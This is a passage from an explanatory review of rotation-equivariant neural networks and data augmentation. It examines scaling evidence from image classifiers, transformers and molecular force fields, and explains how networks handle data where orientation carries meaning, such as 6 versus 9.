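Augmentation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.71 points on average. Hölzl and colleagues take this as a reason to avoid rotation augmentation, but their test images were all upright. The augmented network had to learn four orientations and was tested on only one, so the test didn't measure its ability to recognize rotated images. The drop was also about one point or less on the three largest collections. Turning images by random angles of up to 30 degrees, which is closer to how people tilt a camera, lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.97 points.

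### How reliable is the break-even point?

The C4 network's lead was generally smaller on larger collections. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line to the nine results, with N as the number of training images:

lead in points ≈ 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N

The advantage falls by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in data, from about 14 points at 10,000 images to about 4 at 100,000, and reaches zero at about 267,000.

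Only PCam is anywhere near that size, and the next largest collection has fewer than 80,000 images. The line also compares different collections instead of different amounts of the same one, so it mixes the effect of size with other differences between the collections. For example, the C4 network gained 2.7 points on SUN397 but 9.5 on Food-101, which has more images. Aircraft also has a large influence, since removing it lowers the slope from 9.72 to 6.23 points and moves the break-even point to more than 500,000 images.

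The paper also reports an "11× data multiplier" for the break-even point. This appears to be 267,000 divided by the average training set size, which was about 23,000 images when averaged on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't mean that built-in rotation makes one labelled image as useful as eleven.

Some evidence comes from beyond the break-even point. On ImageNet-V2, a test set collected the same way as ImageNet, the ordinary network trained on ImageNet led the C4 network by 4.45 points. But it had six times as many parameters, and extra capacity is most useful when there is a lot to learn, so a wider C4 network might have kept up.

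A second comparison used transformers. Hölzl and colleagues adapted the equivariant design by Zaheer and colleagues to C4 and compared it with CvT-13, an ordinary transformer that includes some convolutions. The equivariant network led on all nine collections, by 10.54 points on average. The trend with size was too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out Aircraft steepened it to 9.90 points per tenfold increase, although the same omission had flattened the trend in the first comparison. The lead does seem to shrink as datasets grow, but the 267,000 figure is not very reliable.

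*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) tested only equivariant transformers with up to 500,000 parameters on a small set of aerial images, and it leaves open whether the results hold for larger networks and datasets.

### Weak opponents

The ordinary networks trained from scratch were poor classifiers. On Oxford Pets, accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the same design after pre-training. With 3,300 images in batches of 256, 300 passes through the data give only about 4,000 weight updates, which is very little training for a network with 50 million parameters. Part of the C4 network's lead may therefore come from having fewer weights to fit.

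Hölzl and colleagues reject this explanation. They point out that two versions of the C4 network with the same number of parameters differed by 4.97 points, but this compares C4 networks only with each other. When they replaced both ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-C4 with much smaller versions, ConvNeXt-C4's lead shrank from 11.84 points to 4.80. They see this as a hint that larger C4 networks would gain even more, but it could equally mean that a smaller ordinary network performs better when the training set is small.

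A stronger control would be an ordinary network with as few weights as the C4 network, or one that shares its filters across the wrong rotations, as in Adly's experiment with petals.

### What pre-training changed

After pre-training, the ordinary network outperformed the C4 network on all nine collections, by 2.84 points on average. According to the table, pre-training added 27 points to the ordinary network and 14 to the C4 network, although the abstract describes the benefit as similar for both.

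On CIFAR-100, pre-training lowered the C4 network's accuracy from 75.7 to 62.5 per cent. The C4 network trained from scratch beat both pre-trained networks, which suggests that 30 passes with these settings weren't enough. Without CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's average lead is about 2.3 points.

Hölzl and colleagues also found that built-in rotation helped most on the datasets where pre-training helped the ordinary network most (a rank correlation of 0.80). They conclude that the two make up for the same gaps in the data. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because both gains are measured against the same baseline. If the ordinary network happens to do badly on Aircraft, both gains will be large there even if they have different causes.

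On eight of the nine collections, an ordinary pre-trained network beat the C4 network trained from scratch, usually by a wide margin. Anyone who chooses an equivariant design usually has to pre-train it themselves. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that no fully equivariant counterparts of ViT or DINOv2, two widely used pre-trained image models, are publicly available. It also reports that making one by forcing the weights of an ordinary pre-trained model to be equivariant reduced accuracy.

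### Equivariant features, changeable answers

The most accurate C4 network wasn't an invariant classifier. Only 69 per cent of its labels stayed the same after a quarter-turn, against 90 per cent for the augmented network. Its features, however, changed predictably when the image was turned. Hölzl and colleagues gave each network an image and its quarter-turned copy, then fitted a linear formula to predict one set of features from the other. The formula explained 96 per cent of the variance for the C4 network, 37 per cent for the augmented one and 28 per cent for the ordinary one. Augmentation therefore made the labels more stable without making the features change as predictably as the C4 network's.

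The researchers tested how much the final layer relies on its separate weights for each orientation by replacing the four blocks of weights with their average, which makes the output invariant. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points for networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points for pre-trained ones. Some of that loss probably occurred because they didn't retrain the layer after the change.

A fairer estimate comes from the version of ConvNeXt-C4 built and trained to be exactly invariant to quarter-turns. It scored 4.97 points below the standard C4 network but 5.29 above the ordinary one, so a user who needs exact invariance keeps about half of the average gain. On scenes, however, the invariant version was eight points worse than the ordinary network.

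### Why didn't symmetric data gain more?

Built-in rotation should help most with images that have no natural upright position. To test this, Hölzl and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell a collection's original images from copies rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees. A score of 50 per cent means the classifier can't tell them apart, so the collection has no preferred orientation. The best achievable score is 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the random rotations are by 0 degrees and leave the image unchanged.

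PCam scored 50.2 per cent and Aircraft 87.6 per cent (slightly above the limit, presumably by chance). But the C4 network gained 1.85 points on PCam and 27.87 on Aircraft, the opposite of what one would expect. Across all nine datasets, the researchers found no correlation stronger than 0.5 between symmetry and gain, and they conclude that the amount of data matters instead.

Nine collections are too few to separate the effects of symmetry and size well, though. PCam is both the most symmetric collection and the largest, while Aircraft is the most strongly oriented and one of the smallest. A rank correlation across nine collections would also have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely by chance, so a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

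The most likely explanation for the gain on upright aircraft is the same as for brain scans. Small patterns such as edges and curves run in many directions even when the whole image is upright. The C4 network's final layer can still use the fact that aeroplanes are usually level.

### A CNN trained on growing amounts of turbulence

*Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) varied the amount of data for a single task, estimating the effect of eddies too small for a fluid simulation to represent. The equivariant CNN had a lower error than the ordinary CNN at every dataset size, with or without augmentation, and it improved faster as data were added. On photographs, by contrast, the lead of equivariant networks shrank with more data.

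The ordinary CNN without augmentation nearly caught up with the augmented one on the full dataset, as one would expect if turbulence data already contain the same patterns in many orientations. The paper concludes that equivariance matters less for very large models and datasets, but that those typical in this field are much smaller.

In the same study, however, among networks that use only the flow at a single point, the equivariant version had a higher error than both ordinary versions at every dataset size. Its symmetry came from a local coordinate frame instead of group convolutions, so how designers build in a symmetry can matter as much as whether they do.

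### Transformers with more data and more computation

The largest studies of scale don't use CNNs. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how solid objects move when they fall and collide. Each network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts them at the next. The equivariant transformer had symmetry under three-dimensional rotations, reflections and shifts built in.

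In the first experiment, every network had the same computing budget, but the number of distinct examples varied by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when training ran for thousands of passes over the data. When there was enough data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer was still ahead.

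The second experiment varied the computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic), with practically unlimited data. For a budget C, the lowest achievable errors followed

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268    equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's throughout. The two exponents are too close to tell apart statistically, so the experiment does not show the advantage growing or shrinking. By these formulas, the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times the computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

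However, these are nominal FLOPs, which Brehmer and colleagues calculated from network size and the number of examples, without accounting for how efficiently a graphics card does the work. Their equivariant transformer used many small operations that left the hardware partly idle. Two models with the same nominal count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, which would cancel most of the benefit of a twelvefold reduction in FLOPs.

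Brehmer and colleagues argue that nominal FLOPs are still the best guide to what well-optimised software could achieve. The ConvNeXt-C4 code doubled in speed after restructuring, which gives their argument some support. But for someone paying for computing time today, hours are a more useful measure than FLOPs. The experiment covers only one task, and its largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

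### Steeper scaling in force fields

Chemists use force fields to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. The error fell in proportion to 1/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation, so a larger γ means that the error falls faster as computation increases. The last column shows the error that remains after a tenfold increase in computation.

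| Network | How it represents geometry | γ | Error after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw positions, no built-in rotation | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Detailed patterns on a sphere | 0.40 | 40% |

If these trends continue, the equivariant networks' lead will grow with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical graphics cards and found the same ordering, so the result doesn't depend on nominal FLOPs. Augmentation didn't help the unconstrained network catch up. When that network trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting but left γ at about 0.14.

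It is less clear that symmetry causes the difference. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all built to handle rotation, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, and EGNN is much closer to the unconstrained network than to eSEN. Giving eSEN more detailed spherical patterns also raised its exponent without making the model more symmetric. A richer description of geometry probably explains much of the improvement. The largest eSEN model had only 3.7 million parameters, so the trend may not extend to much larger models.

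### AlphaFold 3 and the move to unconstrained models

Many developers of molecular models have instead left out built-in rotational symmetry. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Its predecessor used coordinate frames that turn with parts of the protein. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced these with a diffusion model that works on raw atomic coordinates, and they randomly rotated the structures during training. They found that built-in equivariance to rotation wasn't required and left it out to simplify the design.

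AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than many specialised tools, but this doesn't show that dropping equivariance helped, because the team also changed many other components. Rotation also plays a limited part in the task, because the main inputs are chemical sequences and formulas, which have no orientation. Only the component that produces coordinates has to handle rotation.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several later models that followed AlphaFold 3. One is TransIP, a force field built on a general-purpose transformer. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), which introduced it, describes an extra training objective that rewards equivariant features. TransIP's architecture is therefore not constrained to be equivariant, but its training still uses knowledge of the symmetry.

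*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the scaling results. Its largest force field has 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On a standard test of finding stable materials, it scored an F1 of 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the network with the steepest scaling in the table above.

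Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on molecules. It predicted energies more accurately than eSEN on all seven parts of the test and forces more accurately on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and they estimate that the two models took about the same total computation to train.

They offer a rough calculation of why rotation is learnable. Suppose that an atom's surroundings matter out to 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the energy changes noticeably when a neighbour moves by 0.1. The neighbour can then occupy about

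4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

distinguishable places on the sphere, so about 20,000 rotated copies would cover it. A large dataset supplies many of these already, because similar groups of atoms occur in different orientations. By contrast, teaching a network that the order in which it receives 30 neighbours doesn't matter would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits. Almost all force fields build in that symmetry.

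The remaining errors can still change the result of a calculation. Titanium has an unstable crystal form in which the forces cancel exactly by symmetry. An equivariant model keeps the crystal in this form, but the unconstrained model's tiny asymmetries caused the crystal to shift to a different structure. Bigi and colleagues recommend averaging over rotations or explicitly restoring the crystal's symmetry in such calculations.

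### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differed in how much data and compute they had. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, augmentation made up for a lack of data but not for a lack of compute. Hölzl and colleagues limited the number of labelled images, and pre-training on ImageNet made up for most of that shortage. Bigi and colleagues had large datasets and enough compute for the extra passes.

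The kind of input matters too. A transformer that receives coordinates has an easy way to learn rotation because it weights the influence of one point on another using products of their coordinates, and rotation leaves the dot product of two points unchanged. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and it is still 1 after a quarter-turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

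Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that small transformers learned to use this shortcut. After the transformers were trained on 16 rotated copies of each three-dimensional shape, their weights between points stayed nearly the same when a new shape was rotated. They also handled larger rotations than any in their training data. An ordinary CNN lacks this shortcut because it compares pixels with filters fixed to a grid, so the success of unconstrained molecular models is weak evidence about CNNs.

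Equivariant layers can also restrict a network too much. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that, in some small networks, making every layer equivariant reduces the range of functions the network can represent, even when the target function is equivariant. This could matter more when there is enough data to learn fine detail.

Finally, the advantage can depend on how long the networks are trained. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), equivariant networks beat networks trained with data augmentation even on large datasets, but every network was trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. When one run continued far beyond that limit, the augmented network's error kept approaching the equivariant network's. The paper estimates that closing the gap completely would take an extremely large number of passes.

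## What happens when orientation carries information?

If orientation helps determine the label, a fully invariant network can't use it and is less accurate as a result. Training on every rotation has much the same effect. The drop in accuracy is unavoidable when one class is a rotated version of another, and it can be large even when orientation is only a strong hint. Designers can avoid much of it by keeping the symmetry in the early layers, where it suits edges and textures, and relaxing it in later ones.

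### The 6 and the 9

Suppose a 6 turned upside down looks exactly like a 9. A rotation-invariant network must give both digits the same output, so it gets one of them wrong.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives a general limit. For each orbit, let p be the share of its images that have the orbit's most common label, and let c_p be the fraction of all images whose orbits have that share. Then

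accuracy ≤ Σ_p c_p p

In a set with equal numbers of 6s and 9s, every orbit is split evenly between the two labels, so a rotation-invariant classifier can be at most 50 per cent accurate. With all ten digits in equal numbers and no other conflicts, the limit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent.

In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) built an extreme case in which the label depends only on orientation. They took only the 6s from MNIST and rotated them by random angles, labelling each digit "6" if it was within 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. A group CNN with full rotational symmetry scored 50.0 per cent, and more data would not have helped.

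Networks can usually tell handwritten 6s and 9s apart after rotation, because a handwritten 9 is rarely an exact copy of a rotated 6. The best networks mislabel less than 1 per cent of rotated MNIST, but even they would mislabel about 10 per cent if the two digits were exact copies.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) uses digits to distinguish three cases. Invariance to half-turns is correct for a 0, which keeps its label, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. For a 4 it is "extrinsic", because an upside-down 4 doesn't occur in the data. In the extrinsic case, the constraint doesn't contradict any label, but it may still help or hurt.

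### Augmentation makes the same assumption

Rotation augmentation has the same limit. If the training set contains 6s and 9s at every angle, the same picture is labeled "6" half the time and "9" half the time. Predicting 0.5 for each then gives the lowest average loss, even for an ordinary CNN that could represent any answer. The error therefore comes from assuming that rotation doesn't matter, whether that assumption is in the layers or in the training data.

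Augmentation is easier to restrict than built-in symmetry, though. Rotating training digits by up to 30 degrees either way never makes a 6 look like a 9. The angles built into a group CNN must form a group, so a designer who wants quarter-turns also has to accept half-turns.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) found similar drops in score with rotation augmentation and with built-in equivariance on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes in 40 categories. The shapes are already aligned in the usual version of the collection. On aligned test shapes, an ordinary transformer scored 78.1 per cent without augmentation and 62.0 per cent when trained with random three-dimensional rotations. An equivariant network scored 60.1 per cent, but it had a different design, so the closeness of the two lower scores may be partly chance.

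### Choosing a group that fits the data

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, compared 57 networks on three versions of MNIST, one with upright digits, one with rotated digits, and one with digits both rotated and mirrored. Each version had 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images, and the networks had roughly equal numbers of parameters.

The table shows the percentage of digits that three of the networks mislabelled. C16 contains 16 rotations, and D16 adds their mirror images.

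| Built-in symmetry | Upright | Rotated | Rotated and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 2.48 | 5.19 |
| C16 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.93 |
| D16 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.62 |

In each column, the network whose symmetry matches the data has the lowest error. D16 ignores rotation and mirroring, so the three versions are nearly identical to it as inputs and its error stays almost the same. On upright digits, its error is twice that of a network without built-in symmetry. Adly's control with misaligned rotations also did worse than an unconstrained network.

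Weiler and Cesa suggest that networks confuse 4 with 7, because a mirror image followed by a quarter-turn makes a 4 look like a 7. The errors on upright digits fit this explanation well. All five groups that combine mirror images with quarter-turns had errors between 1.64 and 1.69 per cent, while D6, which has mirror images but no quarter-turns, had an error of 1.00 per cent. The evidence for confusion between 6 and 9 is weaker. C6 includes the half-turn that makes a 6 look like a 9, yet its error was only 0.84 per cent, about the same as with no rotation.

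### Small patterns turn even when pictures don't

A photograph of a street has a clear top and bottom, but its edges and textures run in many directions. Weiler and Cesa therefore distinguish local symmetry, which applies to small patterns, from global symmetry, which applies to the whole image. Early layers process small patches, so a network can use rotated filters to build in rotational symmetry there, then drop it in later layers, which cover more of the image. Weiler and Cesa call this group restriction.

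The four edge filters from the first section gave 3, 0, −3, 0 on the upright patch and 0, 3, 0, −3 on the turned one. In a group CNN, the next layer must treat the four numbers alike. After a restriction, the next layer treats them as four ordinary feature maps with separate weights, so it can learn that a high first number means "bright on the right" and a high second number means "bright at the top". So a network can share its filters for loops and strokes across all angles and still learn that a 6 has its loop at the bottom.

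Weiler and Cesa tested this on upright digits by dropping all built-in symmetry after different numbers of layers. The table shows the error rates in percent.

| Layers before the symmetry is dropped | Starting with C16 | Starting with D16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never dropped | 0.95 | 1.68 |

Five constrained layers worked best, leaving only one convolutional layer free to use orientation. The D16 network went from worst to best, as its mistakes on the 50,000 test digits fell from about 840 to about 340. The network without built-in symmetry made about 410. Reflection symmetry is evidently useful for strokes, even though it is misleading for whole digits.

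### The same idea on photographs

For photographs, Weiler and Cesa took WideResNet, an established CNN with three main blocks, and replaced its convolutions with equivariant ones. They could choose a different symmetry group for each block and kept the original training settings. These are the error percentages on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Symmetry in the three blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
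| None | 3.87 | 18.80 |
| Mirror images only, in all three | 3.36 | 17.97 |
| C8, then C4, then none | 3.20 | 16.47 |
| D8, then D4, then mirror images only | 3.13 | 16.76 |
| D8, then D4, then D4 | 2.91 | 16.22 |

Every equivariant version beat the original, although the photographs are upright. These versions also did more computation, because Weiler and Cesa widened them to match the original's parameter count. But a narrower version of the fourth network had about as many channels as the original and still had lower errors (3.28 and 17.42 per cent).

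The network in the last row did best even though it kept quarter-turn symmetry through its last layer and had an invariant output, which complicates the advice to drop rotation in later layers. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so keeping the symmetry may not have helped. But it clearly did little harm, probably because no CIFAR class looks like another upside down.

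The gain was larger on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training photographs but a higher resolution of 96 by 96 pixels. A network that reduced its symmetry from block to block cut the error from 12.7 to 9.8 per cent. Weiler and Cesa suggest that higher-resolution images contain more local detail for rotated filters to detect.

### Learning how much symmetry to keep

Group restriction requires the designer to decide where the symmetry ends. A simpler option is to keep every layer equivariant and let only the classifier weight the orientations separately. This is how Hölzl and colleagues' standard ConvNeXt-C4 beat its invariant version by five points.

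Romero and Lohit instead use training to set how rotation-equivariant each layer is. A normal group convolution computes responses for all orientations, while their partial group convolution computes them only for angles between −θ and θ. Training adjusts θ along with the other weights. At θ = 180 degrees the layer is fully equivariant, and at θ = 0 it is an ordinary convolution.

If θ is 90 degrees and an upright stroke produces a response at orientation 0, turning the image upside down would move that response to 180 degrees. That is outside the range, so the layer no longer outputs the response, and later layers can detect the difference. On the task with turned 6s, where the fully symmetric network could do no better than chance, the partial network scored 100 per cent.

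The next table gives accuracy on standard image sets. The group CNNs approximated continuous rotation by sampling 16 orientations in the small networks and 8 in the deeper ones.

| Network | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 97.2% | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Small, full symmetry | 99.2% | 86.6% | 51.6% |
| Small, partial symmetry | 99.2% | 89.1% | 57.3% |
| 13 layers, ordinary | 96.9% | 91.2% | 67.1% |
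| 13 layers, full symmetry | 98.5% | 90.6% | 67.7% |
| 13 layers, partial symmetry | 98.8% | 92.0% | 70.8% |

Partial symmetry was no less accurate than full symmetry on rotated digits, and it was more accurate on photographs in both sizes of network. Full symmetry helped the small networks on CIFAR-10 but slightly hurt the deeper ones, unlike in Weiler and Cesa's experiment. The smaller differences are not very reliable, since Romero and Lohit report 89.1 per cent in one table and 87.5 in another for what appears to be the same network.

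They also tried relaxing the symmetry only at the end, by replacing the final pooling with a small trainable network. On both sets of photographs, this was about one point worse than using partial symmetry throughout the network. Partial layers can also use less time and memory, because a narrower range needs fewer orientations. On CIFAR-10, both fell by a factor of up to 2.5.

The method still requires the designer to choose the full group from which training selects a range. Training was also unstable for discrete groups, such as mirroring, so Romero and Lohit had to reduce the learning rate tenfold for the part that selects group elements.

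### Approximately equivariant layers

Another approach keeps all the orientations but allows small departures from the symmetry. Romero and Lohit describe a design by Finzi and colleagues that runs an equivariant layer and an unconstrained layer side by side and combines their outputs. If the unconstrained layer's weights stay near zero, the result is almost equivariant. If preferring one orientation helps the network fit the data, those weights can grow.

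In the earlier example, the second layer turned the responses 3, 0, −3, 0 into 6, 12, −6, −12. Suppose the unconstrained layer also adds a tenth of the first input to the first output. The upright patch now gives 6.3, 12, −6, −12. The turned patch still gives −12, 6, 12, −6, because its first input is 0. The two lists are no longer exact shifts of each other, so later layers can distinguish the patches, but the lists are still very close to being shifts.

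Running two layers instead of one adds many parameters and takes more time.

### Telling the network which way is up

A network can also stay exactly equivariant and receive the orientation as an extra input. For example, each picture of a digit could come with an arrow pointing to the top of the page. An upright 6 would have an arrow pointing up, while a 9 turned upside down to look like a 6 would have an arrow pointing down. If the picture and arrow always turn together, the network can treat all rotations of a picture and its arrow alike without confusing the two digits.

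In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested this on three-dimensional point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. They built a convolutional architecture, Rapidash, whose symmetry and inputs they could change while keeping the other components fixed.

One task was to label the parts of aligned objects from the ShapeNet collection. The score was the overlap between predicted and true parts, where 100 is perfect. The reference frame was a set of arrows marking the object's standard pose.

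| Network | Aligned objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant to shifts only | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| Rotation built in, using distances only | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Rotation built in, using directions too | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| The same, with a reference frame | 85.4 | 85.4 |

On aligned objects, ignoring orientation lowered the direction-aware network's score by about one point, and the reference frame restored it. The score of a network limited to distances between points fell by six, so a crude way of building in symmetry can lower the score more than the symmetry itself does. Widening the shift-only network barely changed its score, even though each pass through the data then took about ten times as long.

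The last figure in the table depends on knowing how each object has been rotated, because the reference frame has to rotate with it. When the object's pose is unknown, this frame is unavailable and the figure should be about 84.

Vadgama and colleagues' results on human motion are mixed, although they conclude that a reference frame consistently improves performance. The networks learned from only 200 examples to predict how a person would move. When they received velocities as arrows, the frame lowered the error slightly, from 4.77 to 4.69. Without velocities, it raised the error from 5.43 to 5.73. The shift-only network had an error of 5.56 on movements in their original orientation and 52.68 on rotated ones.

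They also broke the symmetry more crudely by supplying raw coordinates as plain numbers that don't turn with the object. This lowered the prediction error for two molecular properties by 3 to 5 per cent and raised it for a third by 1 per cent. These changes are small compared with the gap to the shift-only network, whose error was about double on one property.

### Can a test show whether to augment?

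It isn't always obvious whether a dataset has preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues developed a test for this, which scores a dataset by how accurately a classifier can tell original examples from rotated ones. Hölzl and colleagues applied the test to their nine image collections.

For a group of r rotations, let θ_i be the share of the data in orientation i. The best possible score is

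1 − ½ Σ_i min(1/r, θ_i)

If 70 per cent of a collection is upright and 10 per cent is at each of the other three quarter-turns, the sum is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 and the score is 72.5 per cent. Scores for quarter-turns range from 50 to 87.5 per cent, and MNIST scored 86.9 per cent.

If the test images share the training images' preferred orientation, a high score doesn't rule out a failure on rotated images, like the one that CNNs trained on upright MNIST showed earlier.

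But you can't tell from the score whether augmentation will hurt. ModelNet40 scored 93.9 per cent, and augmentation lowered performance by 16 points. QM9, a collection of small molecules, scored 98.3, yet augmentation helped or made little difference for nearly all the properties that Lawrence and colleagues predicted. On QM7b, another set of molecules, it roughly halved the error for the dipole moment, an arrow describing how electric charge is distributed. The team measured these effects on test molecules in their original orientations, where augmentation might seem least useful.

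QM9 and ModelNet40 probably differ in why their data are aligned. The software that generated QM9's molecular structures can align them by default, and this convention has little to do with their chemistry. In ModelNet40, an object's orientation gives some clue to what it is.

Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a test in which an untrained equivariant network assigns an orientation to each example, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. On ModelNet40, the predictions were 12.5 per cent accurate, compared with 8.9 per cent after random rotation removed any information orientation carried about the label. For three properties in QM9, the original orientations reduced the error by at most about 5 per cent. This test predicts the effect of augmentation better, but they haven't established a score above which augmentation does harm.

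Local symmetry may also explain why augmentation helps with aligned molecules. When Lawrence and colleagues applied the original test to small groups of neighbouring atoms in QM9, the score fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. On ModelNet40, it fell from 96.6 per cent for whole objects to 55.6 per cent for groups of ten neighbouring points. Small parts occur in many orientations even when whole objects don't, as Weiler and Cesa argued for photographs.

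Theory also gives no simple rule. Lawrence and colleagues extended Elesedy and Zaidi's results on linear models to data with preferred orientations. In the earlier example with nine pixels, three free weights and 20 training examples, an ordinary fit had an expected error of 0.9σ² beyond the noise. Training on all four quarter-turns of each image reduces this to 3σ²/(20 − 3 − 1), or about 0.19σ², however unevenly the orientations occur. Averaging the finished fit over the quarter-turns instead gives 0.3σ² if the data are symmetric. If they aren't, the error can grow without limit, because errors in different weights may cancel on upright images and averaging can remove one but leave the other.

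These formulas apply only when there are more examples than inputs. Modern networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, and in a linear model of this case, augmentation can increase the error even when the correct answer is invariant. This happens when features that change under rotation are closely correlated with features that don't, because augmentation prevents the model from using the changing features as clues.
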